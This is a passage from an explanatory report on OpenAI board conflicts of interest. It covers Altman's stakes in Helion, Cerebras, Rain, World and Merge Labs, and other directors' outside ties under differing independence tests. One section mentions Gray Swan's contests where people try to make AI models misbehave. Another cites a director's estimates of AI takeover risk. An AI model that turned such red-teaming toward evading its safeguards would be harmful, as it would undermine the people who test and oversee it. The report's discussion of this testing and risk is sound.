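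Recusing Altman from negotiations with Helion also doesn't cover the rest of his energy work. If OpenAI signs a 20-year contract with a gas or solar company, it may need less power from Helion in the 2030s, so Altman has a personal interest in deals with Helion's competitors too. That interest is small for power OpenAI needs next year, since Helion has none to sell, and grows with the length of the contract. Recusing him from every long-term electricity purchase would address this conflict, but it would remove OpenAI's chief executive from work that he says takes up a huge part of his time.

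Selling Altman's Helion shares would remove the conflict, but it would be difficult. Few buyers can afford several billion dollars' worth of a private fusion company, and a sale by its best-known supporter could alarm other investors. As a milder remedy, Altman could promise the OpenAI Foundation any gain above the stake's value on a fixed date. He would keep what he had already earned, but a contract between OpenAI and Helion could no longer make him richer. OpenAI could also demand Helion shares in exchange for signing, which would give the Foundation part of the value that OpenAI's name helped create.

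## Altman's chip, identity and brain-interface companies

When OpenAI placed a large order with the chipmaker Cerebras, it obtained a right to shares in the company. It could have asked Helion for a similar right. Altman's stake in Cerebras is tiny compared with his stake in Helion, but OpenAI considered buying Cerebras as early as 2017, and several OpenAI leaders have owned Cerebras shares.

### The 2017 plan to buy Cerebras

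Chipmakers usually cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras, founded in California in 2016, turns the whole wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate. Data travels much faster within a chip than between chips, so an AI model running on this hardware can answer more quickly.

OpenAI took an interest in Cerebras three years before the chip company delivered its first system. In emails quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman and Musk that any purchase would probably "be done through Tesla". An earlier email listed merger terms and further due diligence as items to discuss. It is unclear how far the talks went, and no deal followed.

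Altman first invested in Cerebras that same year, according to *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026). Greg Brockman testified that he owned shares at times when OpenAI was discussing an acquisition (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026). Cerebras also names Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo among its early individual investors, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. D'Angelo did not join OpenAI's board until 2018.

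In an acquisition, any of them who held shares would have been selling to the charity they helped run. If Altman bought his shares before OpenAI became interested in the company, he had an ordinary conflict and needed to disclose it. If he bought them because he knew OpenAI might acquire the company, he used the charity's confidential plans for his own benefit, which would be much worse. The month of his investment is not public, and nobody has shown that he bought shares for that reason.

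AIChief reports that Musk's lawyers say in court filings that he was unaware of all the executives' personal investments. That could mean he knew of none or only some. The emails prove he knew about the possible purchase, but the quoted passages do not mention anyone's shares. Altman told one of Musk's aides that year about Brockman's share in Altman's family office, so he was not hiding every financial tie.

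Musk would have had a conflict of his own if Tesla had bought Cerebras for OpenAI. The others involved knew that he ran Tesla, so they could allow for that when they judged his advice.

### A contract worth more than $20 billion

OpenAI and Cerebras signed a computing agreement in December 2025 and announced it the following month. Altman was asked about a $10 billion deal under cross-examination in May. 杨 also gives that price, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028, in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴*. But Cerebras (2026) values the deal at more than $20 billion for the same capacity in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It is unclear why the figures differ.

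OpenAI can also expand the order to 2 gigawatts by 2030, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. At the same price per megawatt, that would bring the total to about $53 billion.

Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, 86% of it from two customers in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's order was worth about 39 times that year's revenue. Cerebras had withdrawn an earlier attempt to list its shares, and the order gave it a much stronger case to put to investors in May 2026.

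OpenAI got a good deal in return. It lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, which it may waive in some circumstances, and it can end part or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late. Cerebras also agreed to limits on what it may sell to named competitors of OpenAI. Futurum Group reports that OpenAI received warrants, which give it the right to acquire up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. At the listing price of $185, those shares would be worth $6.2 billion, less whatever OpenAI must pay for them. Weinberg expected OpenAI to own about 3% of Cerebras within weeks of the listing (*OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*).

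These terms suggest that OpenAI's negotiators bargained hard, but outsiders cannot tell whether the price was good because they do not know what Nvidia or another supplier would have charged for the same work. It would also help to know who approved the deal. Reuters reports how Altman described his recusals from the Helion and Reddit deals, but not what he told the jury about Cerebras.

### Why reports value Altman's stake at both $3.2 million and $30 million

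Both valuations of Altman's Cerebras stake are correct, but for different dates. Documents from the Musk trial show that he held 89,373 shares. A trial exhibit valued them at the end of 2025, when the latest funding round had priced a share at just over $36, according to *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. Business Insider calculated the higher figure after trading opened on 14 May 2026.

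| Moment | Price per share | Value of Altman's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 funding round | About $36 | $3.2 million |
| Next private round | $89 | $8.0 million |
| Listing price, May 2026 | $185 | $16.5 million |
| Start of trading | $350 | $31.3 million |
| End of first day | About $311 | $27.8 million |

Musk's lawyer showed the jury the $3.2 million figure two days before trading began. Even at the listing price, the shares were worth about five times that much.

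Brockman's holding is slightly smaller. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts it at $14.4 million at the listing price, which implies about 78,000 shares. By the end of the first day of trading it was worth about $24.2 million, according to JBizNews' *Cerebras Lights Up Wall Street With 68% Debut, Mints Two Billionaires*. These gains were on paper, and the share price later fell substantially.

### How much the size of a stake matters

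Neither Altman nor Brockman had much financial reason to let OpenAI overpay Cerebras. Cerebras had about 187 million shares before the listing, so Altman owned roughly 0.05% of the company. If OpenAI overpaid by $100 million and the whole sum went to Cerebras's shareholders, Altman would gain less than $50,000. Brockman would gain about $42,000 but lose some $3.5 million through his OpenAI stake, worth nearly $30 billion.

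Delaware law sets no dollar threshold for a director's material interest, so the same stake can be material for one person and trivial for another. Altman's shares were less than a thousandth of his estimated $4 billion fortune when valued at $3.2 million, and still under 1% at $31 million. The size of D'Angelo's stake is not public. OpenAI's other directors needed to know whether he still had one, and how large it was, before they could consider him disinterested in the Cerebras contract.

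A stake's current value can still be misleading, because the conflict depends on how much a decision could change that value. Altman's shares gained $28 million between the 2025 funding round and the first trade. The OpenAI contract cannot explain all of that gain, since investors were eager to buy stocks connected with AI chips. But if a director had disclosed a $3 million stake during the negotiations, colleagues would have had a poor idea of how much the director could gain unless they also asked how the contract would affect the share price.

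The other directors also had to rely on their colleagues to disclose any holdings. Cerebras's prospectus lists the holdings only of its own directors, top executives and owners of more than 5%. Altman's stake was about a hundredth of that threshold. The company's policy on related-party transactions covers much the same people as the prospectus, along with their families and companies.

Brockman's investments have drawn less attention than Altman's. He testified that he had also invested in Helion and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and that both had signed major partnerships with OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Bay City News reports that Musk's lawyer accused Brockman of a conflict of interest in OpenAI's deals with companies he partly owned. The accusation is accurate for Cerebras, but the conflict is minor if he told OpenAI about his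 shares.

### Altman's promotion of Cerebras

In a video promoting Cerebras's listing, Altman praised the company's chips as the best available for running AI models at high speed. In late September 2026, OpenAI used Nvidia's chips for a new "Ultrafast" version of its GPT-6.1 Sol model. Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week, to their lowest point since the listing. On Friday 2 October, Altman wrote on X that Cerebras was a "close partner", and the following Monday the shares rose as much as 9.5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026).

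Altman gained little from this. Even at the May opening price of $350, a 9.5% rise would have added about $3 million to his holding, and he may have sold some shares by then. OpenAI had far more at stake, because its warrants cover about 370 times as many shares as he held. Citi's analysts had not changed their revenue forecasts for Cerebras after the Nvidia news, 杨 reports, so Altman's reassurance may also have been accurate.

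The warrants keep much of the gain from an OpenAI contract within OpenAI, where it benefits the Foundation along with other shareholders. But a customer that owns part of its supplier has a reason to praise the supplier's products and to keep buying them even after a competitor's products improve. OpenAI's choice of Nvidia for the Ultrafast mode suggests it has resisted that incentive so far.

### Rain AI

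Rain AI was a San Francisco startup designing chips loosely modelled on the brain, which it hoped would use far less energy than ordinary AI chips. Altman personally invested more than $1 million. In 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of Rain's chips once they were available. The letter became public in December 2023, shortly after he returned to OpenAI.

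The letter was not binding, so OpenAI risked very little by signing it. But it helped Rain, which told investors about both the letter and Altman's money. A board that reviews only binding contracts could easily overlook this kind of benefit.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever bought chips under the letter. Rain struggled to raise money and looked for a buyer. OpenAI considered buying the whole company but acquired only some of its patents. Altman probably lost most of his investment, but he still had a conflict of interest in 2019 because nobody knew then that Rain would fail.

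Rain is not among the nine companies on the list that Musk's lawyer showed the jury. Perhaps whoever compiled the list did not count a letter of intent as doing business, or Altman no longer had a holding in Rain by the end of 2025.

### The plan for a new chip company

In the autumn of 2023, shortly before the board dismissed him, Altman was asking investors in the Middle East and elsewhere to fund a new AI chip venture. The plan then grew, and in February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had discussed raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity to make chips.

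Accounts differ on whether the venture was Altman's or OpenAI's. Foley & Lardner, working from press reports, describe talks outside OpenAI to fund Altman's "own AI-related ventures" and say these raised concerns about his loyalty. Data Center Dynamics says OpenAI itself considered the fundraising plan. Raising money for a company that OpenAI would own was part of Altman's job as chief executive, but he may have been taking a corporate opportunity from OpenAI if he was going to own the company himself.

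Delaware's leading case on corporate opportunities is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made sweets and ran soda fountains. He acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares. Under the test that grew out of the case, judges weigh four factors together: whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it would put the director in conflict with the company.

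OpenAI had a good claim to the chip venture on most of these points. Its approach to Cerebras in 2017 and its letter to Rain in 2019 show that it had wanted better access to specialised chips for years. OpenAI would also have been one of the new company's most important customers, and Altman would have been on both sides of any order. Many investors presumably agreed to speak with him because he ran OpenAI.

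The argument about money is less clear. OpenAI could not have paid for chip factories itself, but neither could Altman, and both would have relied on the same outside investors. In 2023 OpenAI also capped its investors' returns, which might have put off people asked for tens of billions of dollars. That would have been a reason for the board to let Altman proceed separately. A director who offers an opportunity to the board first is largely protected if the board turns it down.

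No such company emerged, so Altman did not take the opportunity. OpenAI went on to develop a custom chip with Broadcom, an established chip designer, in a much more modest project than the one he had described to investors. The main unanswered question is what he told the directors in 2023. If they knew about the talks and who would own the new company, he did little wrong. Otherwise, he was using his position at OpenAI to promote a business that the directors had no chance to claim for OpenAI.

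### Tools for Humanity and World

Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity in 2019 and chairs it. The company develops World, called Worldcoin until 2024, which lets people prove online that they are human.

A person who wants to join looks into the Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football. It photographs their irises, and software turns the pattern into a numerical code. World compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody can register twice. The user then has a World ID on their phone, which they can use to show a website that a unique person holds the account without revealing who they are. In many countries, new users also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency, WLD. World cannot tell whether a person wrote a particular message, since a user can still paste in text from ChatGPT.

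Websites used to keep out automated accounts with puzzles that were difficult for computers. AI systems can now solve many of those puzzles, hold a conversation and produce convincing faces and voices. As they improve, a reliable way to prove that someone is human becomes more valuable. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes some of the most capable of these systems, so its products increase demand for what his identity company sells.

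WLD's price suggests that investors see a strong connection between World and OpenAI. It more than doubled in about a week after OpenAI unveiled its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, although Sora had nothing to do with World. About a quarter of all WLD is set aside for Tools for Humanity's staff and investors. The size of Altman's personal stake in the company is not public.

When OpenAI's directors allowed Sora's release, they affected a business their chief executive partly owned, even though they had no transaction to review. Decisions about whether OpenAI's products label the images they make, or whether its AI agents identify themselves to websites, could also affect that business. Better labelling might reduce the need for World. Altman cannot recuse himself from all such decisions and remain chief executive. His influence over demand for World is limited, though, because other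 companies' models would keep imitating people even if OpenAI's stopped.

A contract between OpenAI and Tools for Humanity would be a more ordinary conflict. Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, said in 2024 that the project hoped to work with OpenAI. In January 2026, Forbes reported that OpenAI was considering a social network open only to verified humans and had looked at World's Orb and Apple's Face ID as ways to verify them. Tools for Humanity was not among the nine companies on the list shown in court that May, which suggests that no deal existed by the end of 2025.

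If OpenAI adopted World, Tools for Humanity could gain more new users than it could enrol on its own in years. Suppose OpenAI paid $1 a year for each of 100 million users. The fee would be small for OpenAI, but the contract would make World look like a standard that other websites ought to adopt, and Altman's shares would probably rise in value by far more than the $100 million in annual revenue would justify. Before approving such a contract, OpenAI's directors could reasonably insist that someone who doesn't report to Altman compare World with alternatives such as Face ID.

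### Merge Labs

Altman co-founded Merge Labs with Blania and several scientists. The company, a potential competitor of Musk's Neuralink, is trying to connect brains and computers without implanting electrodes in brain tissue. It hopes to use specially designed molecules and ultrasound to detect and influence nerve cell activity.

In January 2026 Merge announced that it had raised about $250 million, with OpenAI as the largest investor. The size of OpenAI's contribution is not public. Reports valued Merge at around $850 million. OpenAI also agreed to work with Merge on AI models for its research, so the two companies will have more to negotiate.

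Altman reportedly sits on Merge's board but has no equity in the company. At Helion, by contrast, he left the board and kept his shares. If the report is right, a rise in Merge's share price does not make him richer, and OpenAI's investment cannot be a hidden payment to him. That would make it a substantial improvement on the $500 million investment he proposed in Helion.

Altman's seats on the boards of OpenAI and Merge create a conflict of interest, as his seat at Helion did, whether or not he owns shares. If Merge runs short of money, its directors will want OpenAI to invest again, and Altman will know how much OpenAI could afford. Delaware's rules on conflicted deals apply when two companies share a director, even if that director owns no shares in either.

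Altman also has personal reasons to want Merge to succeed. He helped found it, and its failure would embarrass him. He has a continuing business relationship with Blania, who runs a company in which Altman does have a financial interest. A favour to Merge could therefore help someone whose work affects the value of Altman's investments. Merge could also grant him shares later, as companies often do for founders and directors.

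Most of Altman's conflict at Merge is easier to manage than a large shareholding. OpenAI could appoint somebody else to oversee its investment, keep Altman out of decisions about further funding and require him to refuse any future shares. He could also resign from Merge's board, which would end his duty to the company and remove most of the conflict. Resigning from Helion's board did less because he kept shares then valued at about $1.7 billion.

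## Which directors count as independent

When OpenAI considers a deal with Merge, Helion or Cerebras, directors other than Altman have to judge it. OpenAI calls the Foundation's ten other directors independent. Broadly, a director is independent if they have no tie to the company or its managers that would impair the director's judgment. But OpenAI, the IRS, the stock exchanges and California's attorney general use different tests, so a director can pass one and fail another.

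A director can also be independent without being disinterested in a particular decision. Ana doesn't work for the museum or depend on its managers, so the museum could reasonably call her independent, but she would still have a stake in the choice of roofer.

### The competing tests

OpenAI (2019) announced its first rule when it created a for-profit partnership for investors and employees. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any payout to investors and employees. At the time, three of the eight directors worked for OpenAI. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was an early investor, and the published rule did not specify whether its investment counted as a stake held by Hoffman.

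An earlier version of OpenAI's web page about its structure used a simpler test, under which independent directors did not own equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that no board member could hold a financial interest in the company. That was probably an overstatement, because Brockman and Sutskever, who were directors until November 2023, were also employees, and the 2019 rule let a minority of directors hold stakes.

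OpenAI's own rules keep directors from profiting personally when they vote on its profits, but they don't cover a director's other companies. Adam D'Angelo, for example, could vote on the prices his company Quora pays OpenAI for the models it offers through Poe. The tax and stock exchange tests generally do more to cover a director's other companies and less to cover a personal stake in OpenAI's profits.

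| Test | A director fails by | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 voting rule | Holding a stake in its for-profit partnership, if investors' interests and the mission may conflict | Interests in rivals, suppliers and customers |
| OpenAI's later test | Owning equity in OpenAI | Interests in rivals, suppliers and customers |
| Form 990 | Working for OpenAI, earning over $10,000 from it besides directors' fees, or having a reportable deal with it, personally or through relatives or a company insiders control | Shares in OpenAI; companies in which insiders hold 35% or less |
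| New York Stock Exchange | Having worked for the company within three years, earning over $120,000 in a year besides directors' fees, or working for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater | Shares in the company; no specific rule on rivals |
| Nasdaq | Similar ties, but the payment limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | Shares in the company; no specific rule on rivals |
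| California's 2025 condition | Being an employee or manager, or having any relationship or interest that Group's board thinks could compromise judgment | The board judges its own members |

The two exchanges' payment limits can produce opposite results for the same director. Suppose a director runs a startup with $100 million in revenue that pays OpenAI $10 million a year, and OpenAI's own revenue is $20 billion. The New York Stock Exchange's limit is 2% of the startup's revenue, or $2 million, so the director fails the test. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the revenue of the company receiving the payment, in this case OpenAI, so the limit is $1 billion and the director passes. If Group lists its shares, its choice of exchange could therefore affect which directors get Delaware's legal presumption that they are disinterested.

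On both exchanges, a director who stays under the limits is independent only if the board also concludes that no other relationship compromises the director. Owning shares doesn't disqualify a director on either exchange, and listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock. If Group did the same, eight of the Foundation's directors would gain a personal interest in Group's share price, so they would fail OpenAI's old test but could still pass the exchanges' tests.

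### What the attorneys general required

The conditions published by the Delaware Department of Justice in October 2025 contain no test of independence. Instead, they require two Foundation directors to stay off Group's board, and one of those two must chair the Safety and Security Committee. This Foundation committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

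Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, a majority of Group's directors must be independent "in the determination of the PBC Board". Only independent directors may sit on Group's committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance.

OpenAI calls eight of Group's nine voting directors independent, so three of them could lose that status and the board would still have the promised independent majority. The committee rule is stricter, because a director who fails the independence test cannot serve on any of the three committees.

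California's wording could cover a rival company, a supplier or a close friendship, but Group's directors decide whether it applies to their colleagues. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an essay critical of the reorganisation, presents the condition alongside OpenAI's list of independent directors, which includes D'Angelo and Taylor. Boards of listed companies make similar judgments, but shareholders can normally vote those directors out. Group's directors answer to the Foundation's board, whose members elect one another, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

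Not For Private Gain accepts that the commitment to a majority-independent board survived the reorganisation. A stock market listing might not reinforce that commitment, though the California condition would still apply. The NYSE and Nasdaq waive their own rule that most directors be independent if one shareholder controls more than half the votes for directors, and the Foundation controls all of them.

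### What the 2024 tax return shows

The charity's Form 990 lists eight of its nine voting directors as independent at the end of 2024, all but Altman. OpenAI's for-profit companies paid those eight about $971,000 that year. D'Angelo, Taylor and Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 for an estimated five hours a week, or nearly $540 an hour. Form 990 and stock exchange rules disregard ordinary directors' fees in judging independence, because most boards have to pay their members. But these fees came from the businesses the directors were supposed to oversee.

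OpenAI also answered "No" when asked whether the charity had done business with its directors or companies they controlled. This offers limited reassurance because the question doesn't cover the for-profit companies, which sign OpenAI's commercial contracts. The charity itself spent only $7.8 million in 2024, nearly all of it on grants.

Deals with the for-profit companies can affect whether a director counts as independent, but the rule can miss deals involving a business in which insiders together own 35% or less. A director could run a company that spent $50 million a year on OpenAI's models, own 30% of it, and still count as independent if other insiders owned little or none of it.

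OpenAI's report that its directors had no business relationships with each other looks doubtful. The IRS's instructions count serving as directors of the same business as a business relationship, and Taylor and Fidji Simo both sat on the board of the e-commerce company Shopify in 2024. Reporting this would not have changed the number of independent directors, and nothing suggests that Shopify influenced either of them at OpenAI.

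### Adebayo Ogunlesi and the infrastructure investors

Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. He founded Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm that puts clients' money into airports, pipelines, power companies and data centres. Three months before he joined the board, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought GIP for $3 billion in cash and about 12 million BlackRock shares. He became a BlackRock executive and director and continued to lead GIP.

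| Asset or partnership | GIP's or BlackRock's role | Actual or possible link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, a fund for data centres and power | Founded it in September 2024 with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor | Microsoft and MGX own OpenAI shares; Musk's xAI, a rival, joined in 2025 |
| Aligned Data Centers | Agreed in October 2025 to buy it with MGX and other partners for about $40 billion | Could rent space to OpenAI or its cloud suppliers |
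| CyrusOne, a data-centre company | GIP and the investment firm KKR bought it in 2022 for about $15 billion | Could rent space to OpenAI or its cloud suppliers |
| Clearway, a power company | GIP is a part-owner | Could sell electricity to data centres OpenAI uses |
| Microsoft shares | BlackRock's funds hold about 7% of the company for clients | Microsoft is a major OpenAI shareholder and supplier |

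The dealings documented in this table are with OpenAI's shareholders, not with OpenAI itself. The closest connection is through MGX, one of the first funders of Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced a week after Ogunlesi joined the board. When OpenAI negotiates with MGX over Stargate, Ogunlesi is an OpenAI director who also leads a firm that needs MGX's money for other projects.

Microsoft presents a similar problem. In 2025 OpenAI's board had to agree on how much of the reorganised company Microsoft would own, while GIP and Microsoft were partners in the infrastructure fund. OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously, but that doesn't establish whether Ogunlesi voted, since a vote can be unanimous even if some directors don't take part.

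BlackRock's Microsoft shares are less of a concern because the gains on them belong to BlackRock's clients, and BlackRock mainly earns fees. Through Microsoft's 27% stake in Group, those clients indirectly owned almost 2% of OpenAI. Group's board would also need to know about any OpenAI shares that BlackRock's funds hold directly.

The table links the data centres and power companies to OpenAI only through a shared interest in more AI construction. If OpenAI doubled its plans for computing power, investors might pay more for data centres everywhere, including Aligned's. Ogunlesi's firm would then benefit even if OpenAI never signed a contract with any of the firm's companies.

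A lease between OpenAI and Aligned would turn that general interest into an actual conflict. If the lease raised Aligned's value by $1 billion, the fund managers could share up to $200 million at the usual 20% of profits, though Ogunlesi's part is not public. The exchanges' payment limits might not apply to the lease, because they cover payments to a director's employer, and Aligned would belong to funds that BlackRock manages for others.

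### Bret Taylor and Fidji Simo

Taylor's company, Sierra, builds AI agents that handle customer service for other businesses. It uses models from several developers, including OpenAI, so it is a customer. It may also be a competitor, because in October 2025 OpenAI released AgentKit, a set of tools that businesses can use to build their own agents. His position is much like D'Angelo's with Poe, except that Taylor also chairs both boards and has more influence over what they discuss.

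Sierra's payments to OpenAI are not public, but startups that build on other companies' AI models often spend far more than 2% of their revenue on those models. If Sierra spends that much on OpenAI's models, the chair of both companies' boards would fail the New York exchange's test. Thrive Capital, the OpenAI investor that led Helion's June funding round, has also invested in Sierra. The payment limits don't cover ties of that kind.

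It helps that Taylor's conflict is easy to identify. Sierra can also switch to other developers' models, and a general price cut by OpenAI would help Sierra's competitors as much as Sierra. The harder decisions are whether OpenAI should give Sierra special terms or sell its own finished customer-service product.

Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart when she joined the board in March 2024. Instacart was already using OpenAI's models and had built one of the first plug-ins for ChatGPT. She could still count as independent on the 2024 tax return because she owned far less than 35% of Instacart. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, Instacart could have paid OpenAI more than $60 million a year without disqualifying her.

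In August 2025 Simo left OpenAI's board and became head of its applications business, reporting to Altman. Payment limits and look-back periods do not cover a director who may soon want a job from the chief executive she oversees. Simo's conflict of interest over Instacart continued in her new role. Instacart had said she would remain chair of its board, and in December 2025 it became the first company to offer a complete checkout inside ChatGPT.

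### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Kolter joined the board in August 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, partly through public contests in which people try to make them misbehave. OpenAI's January 2025 safety document for its o3-mini model describes a partnership with Gray Swan to test the model's safeguards. OpenAI did not say what, if anything, it paid the company.

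If the committee relies on Gray Swan's results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, Kolter, its chair, is judging his own company's work. And if OpenAI is a paying customer of Gray Swan, halting a release could upset a client. Kolter may also have a commercial reason to demand more outside testing, but more testing would usually serve the Foundation's mission.

A grant to Carnegie Mellon, Kolter's university, is much weaker evidence of a conflict. The charity gave the university $950,000 in 2024 for research on controlling highly capable AI. Twelve other universities and research organisations received grants from the same programme, and Berkeley received the same amount. OpenAI does not connect the grant with Kolter in its return.

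California's independence test covers only Group's board, so it does not apply to Kolter. The conditions guarantee that he stays off that board and receives all the information its members do. They don't specify how independent he must be of the companies that test OpenAI's models, even though his committee can stop a release.

### David Vélez and Robin Vince

Both bank chiefs run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI has publicised Nubank's use of its models in customer service, and BNY signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in February 2025. If OpenAI lists its shares, BNY could also compete for some of the administrative work that listed companies need.

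A percentage limit allows larger payments when the company is larger. BNY has about $20 billion in annual revenue, so it could pay OpenAI almost $400 million a year before Vince failed the New York exchange's test. Nubank's 2024 revenue was about $11.5 billion, which would put Vélez's limit at about $230 million. Taylor could fail over a contract a hundredth of that size.

This makes some sense, because a $50 million contract would barely affect BNY's profits or Vince's pay, while a much smaller one could be vital to a startup. But the $50 million contract could matter a great deal to the OpenAI manager negotiating it, who knows that BNY's chief executive sits on OpenAI's board.

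### Paul Christiano's government and research ties

Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

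Including other companies' models was sensible, because otherwise he might see confidential test results for a rival's unreleased model and then attend an OpenAI board meeting. Federal criminal law also bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as directors, but Delaware law has no comparable ban for company directors.

The announcement doesn't cover the reverse situation, in which Christiano, as a member of the safety committee, may have to consider how OpenAI should respond to CAISI's findings or what information to give the agency. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a request that officials at what appears to be CAISI under a new name report informally to a White House office. If Christiano still works at the agency, an administration that wants something from OpenAI could have influence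 over one of the people overseeing the company's safety.

Christiano also used to help oversee Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him as one of the first five trustees of a body that elects part of the company's board. The trustees had no financial interest in Anthropic. He left in April 2024 to join CAISI's predecessor, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, so most of what he learned as a trustee is probably out of date.

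His old job at OpenAI ended long enough ago to fall outside the exchanges' three-year limit. But former employees can keep equity, and the Foundation did not state in its announcement whether he has any. If he does, he would fail OpenAI's old test of independence, and his committee could have to decide whether to halt a release that would make him richer.

Christiano has shown he is willing to disagree with management in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about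 10% and said of AI laboratories' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

Altman objected to much milder criticism from Toner in 2023. Christiano's candour is better evidence of independent judgment than any of the financial tests, but it doesn't show how much influence he has, and he has no vote on Group's board.

### Brockman's share in Altman's family office

A director can also depend on another director. Greg Brockman has had a share in Altman's family office since 2017, and the two served together on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Brockman would not have counted as independent because he was an employee, but the share also affected whether he was disinterested in decisions about Altman.

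Suppose the board had voted in 2021 on a contract with a startup that the family office partly owned. Brockman would have gained if the startup became more valuable, even without investing in it himself. Because Altman managed the office, his decisions would also have affected Brockman's wealth, giving Brockman a reason to stay on good terms with him. That relationship alone could have meant that Brockman was not disinterested under Delaware law.

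Such a tie could easily go unreported on Form 990, because the IRS's instructions generally require reporting that two directors own parts of the same investment business only if each owns more than 10%. Altman told one of Musk's aides about the share, but that was no substitute for telling the whole board.

### The case for directors with outside ties

OpenAI has so many customers that banning their executives from its board would exclude the leaders of a large share of big companies. Some of these people also have expertise that OpenAI needs. Ogunlesi has spent decades financing expensive infrastructure and may spot a bad data-centre contract that a professor or a retired general would miss. Most people who can judge the safety of an advanced AI model have worked for an AI company, been funded by one or tested its products.

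A successful outside career can make a director more independent. A director who relied on OpenAI's fee of about $140,000 might hesitate to anger the chief executive, but Vélez is a billionaire and does not need the money.

This argument is strongest for Kolter and Christiano, because few people have their expertise. It is weaker for directors who are customers or investors, since OpenAI could hire them as advisers without giving them votes. It is also stronger for one director than for a whole board. OpenAI calls eight of the voting directors on Group's board independent. Four of them, D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez and Vince, run companies that buy from OpenAI, and the firm of a fifth, Ogunlesi, invests in data centres.

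If OpenAI had to decide whether to slow its expansion for safety reasons, all five would have outside business interests that could give them a reason to keep expanding. Recusing them would leave Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. Three would be enough for the committee that Delaware's rules on conflicted deals require, but they would make one of OpenAI's most important decisions without the directors it appointed for their business experience.

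## The 2024 conflict-of-interest policy and the use of recusal

OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy sets out when directors must recuse themselves. The board strengthened the policy in March 2024 but has never published it, so outsiders have to infer its contents from tax returns, a press release, a related whistleblowing policy and Altman's testimony.

### The policy before 2024

OpenAI already had rules on conflicts of interest when it registered as a charity in California in August 2017. The bylaws attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) include an article on deals with interested directors and officers, with a section on a conflict-of-interest policy. The certificate of incorporation in the same filing bars any of the charity's income or assets from going to the personal benefit of a director or officer.

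OpenAI seems to have monitored compliance with its conflict-of-interest policy only lightly. In its tax return for 2021, it told the IRS that the charity's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. Reminders work only if people recognise their own conflicts and are willing to report them. The board was stricter about executives' pay, which a committee of disinterested directors set using data on comparable jobs.

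OpenAI also stated in that return that its documents were available on request. Shortly after Altman's reinstatement in late 2023, WIRED asked for its governing documents, financial statements and conflict rules. OpenAI supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, which excerpts WIRED's article. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI followed industry standards, which since 2022 had included "not publicly distributing additional internal documents". WIRED noted that OpenAI had promised such access in its tax filings since its founding, and argued that the conflict rules could show how much power the new board had over Altman's outside business.

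Federal law requires a charity to show the public its tax returns and its application for tax exemption, but not its conflict policy, so OpenAI did not have to release its policy. OpenAI did give the Associated Press its 2016 application, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The charity's assets at the time included a $10 million loan from Altman, an example of how business between a charity and its director can benefit the charity.

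### The WilmerHale review

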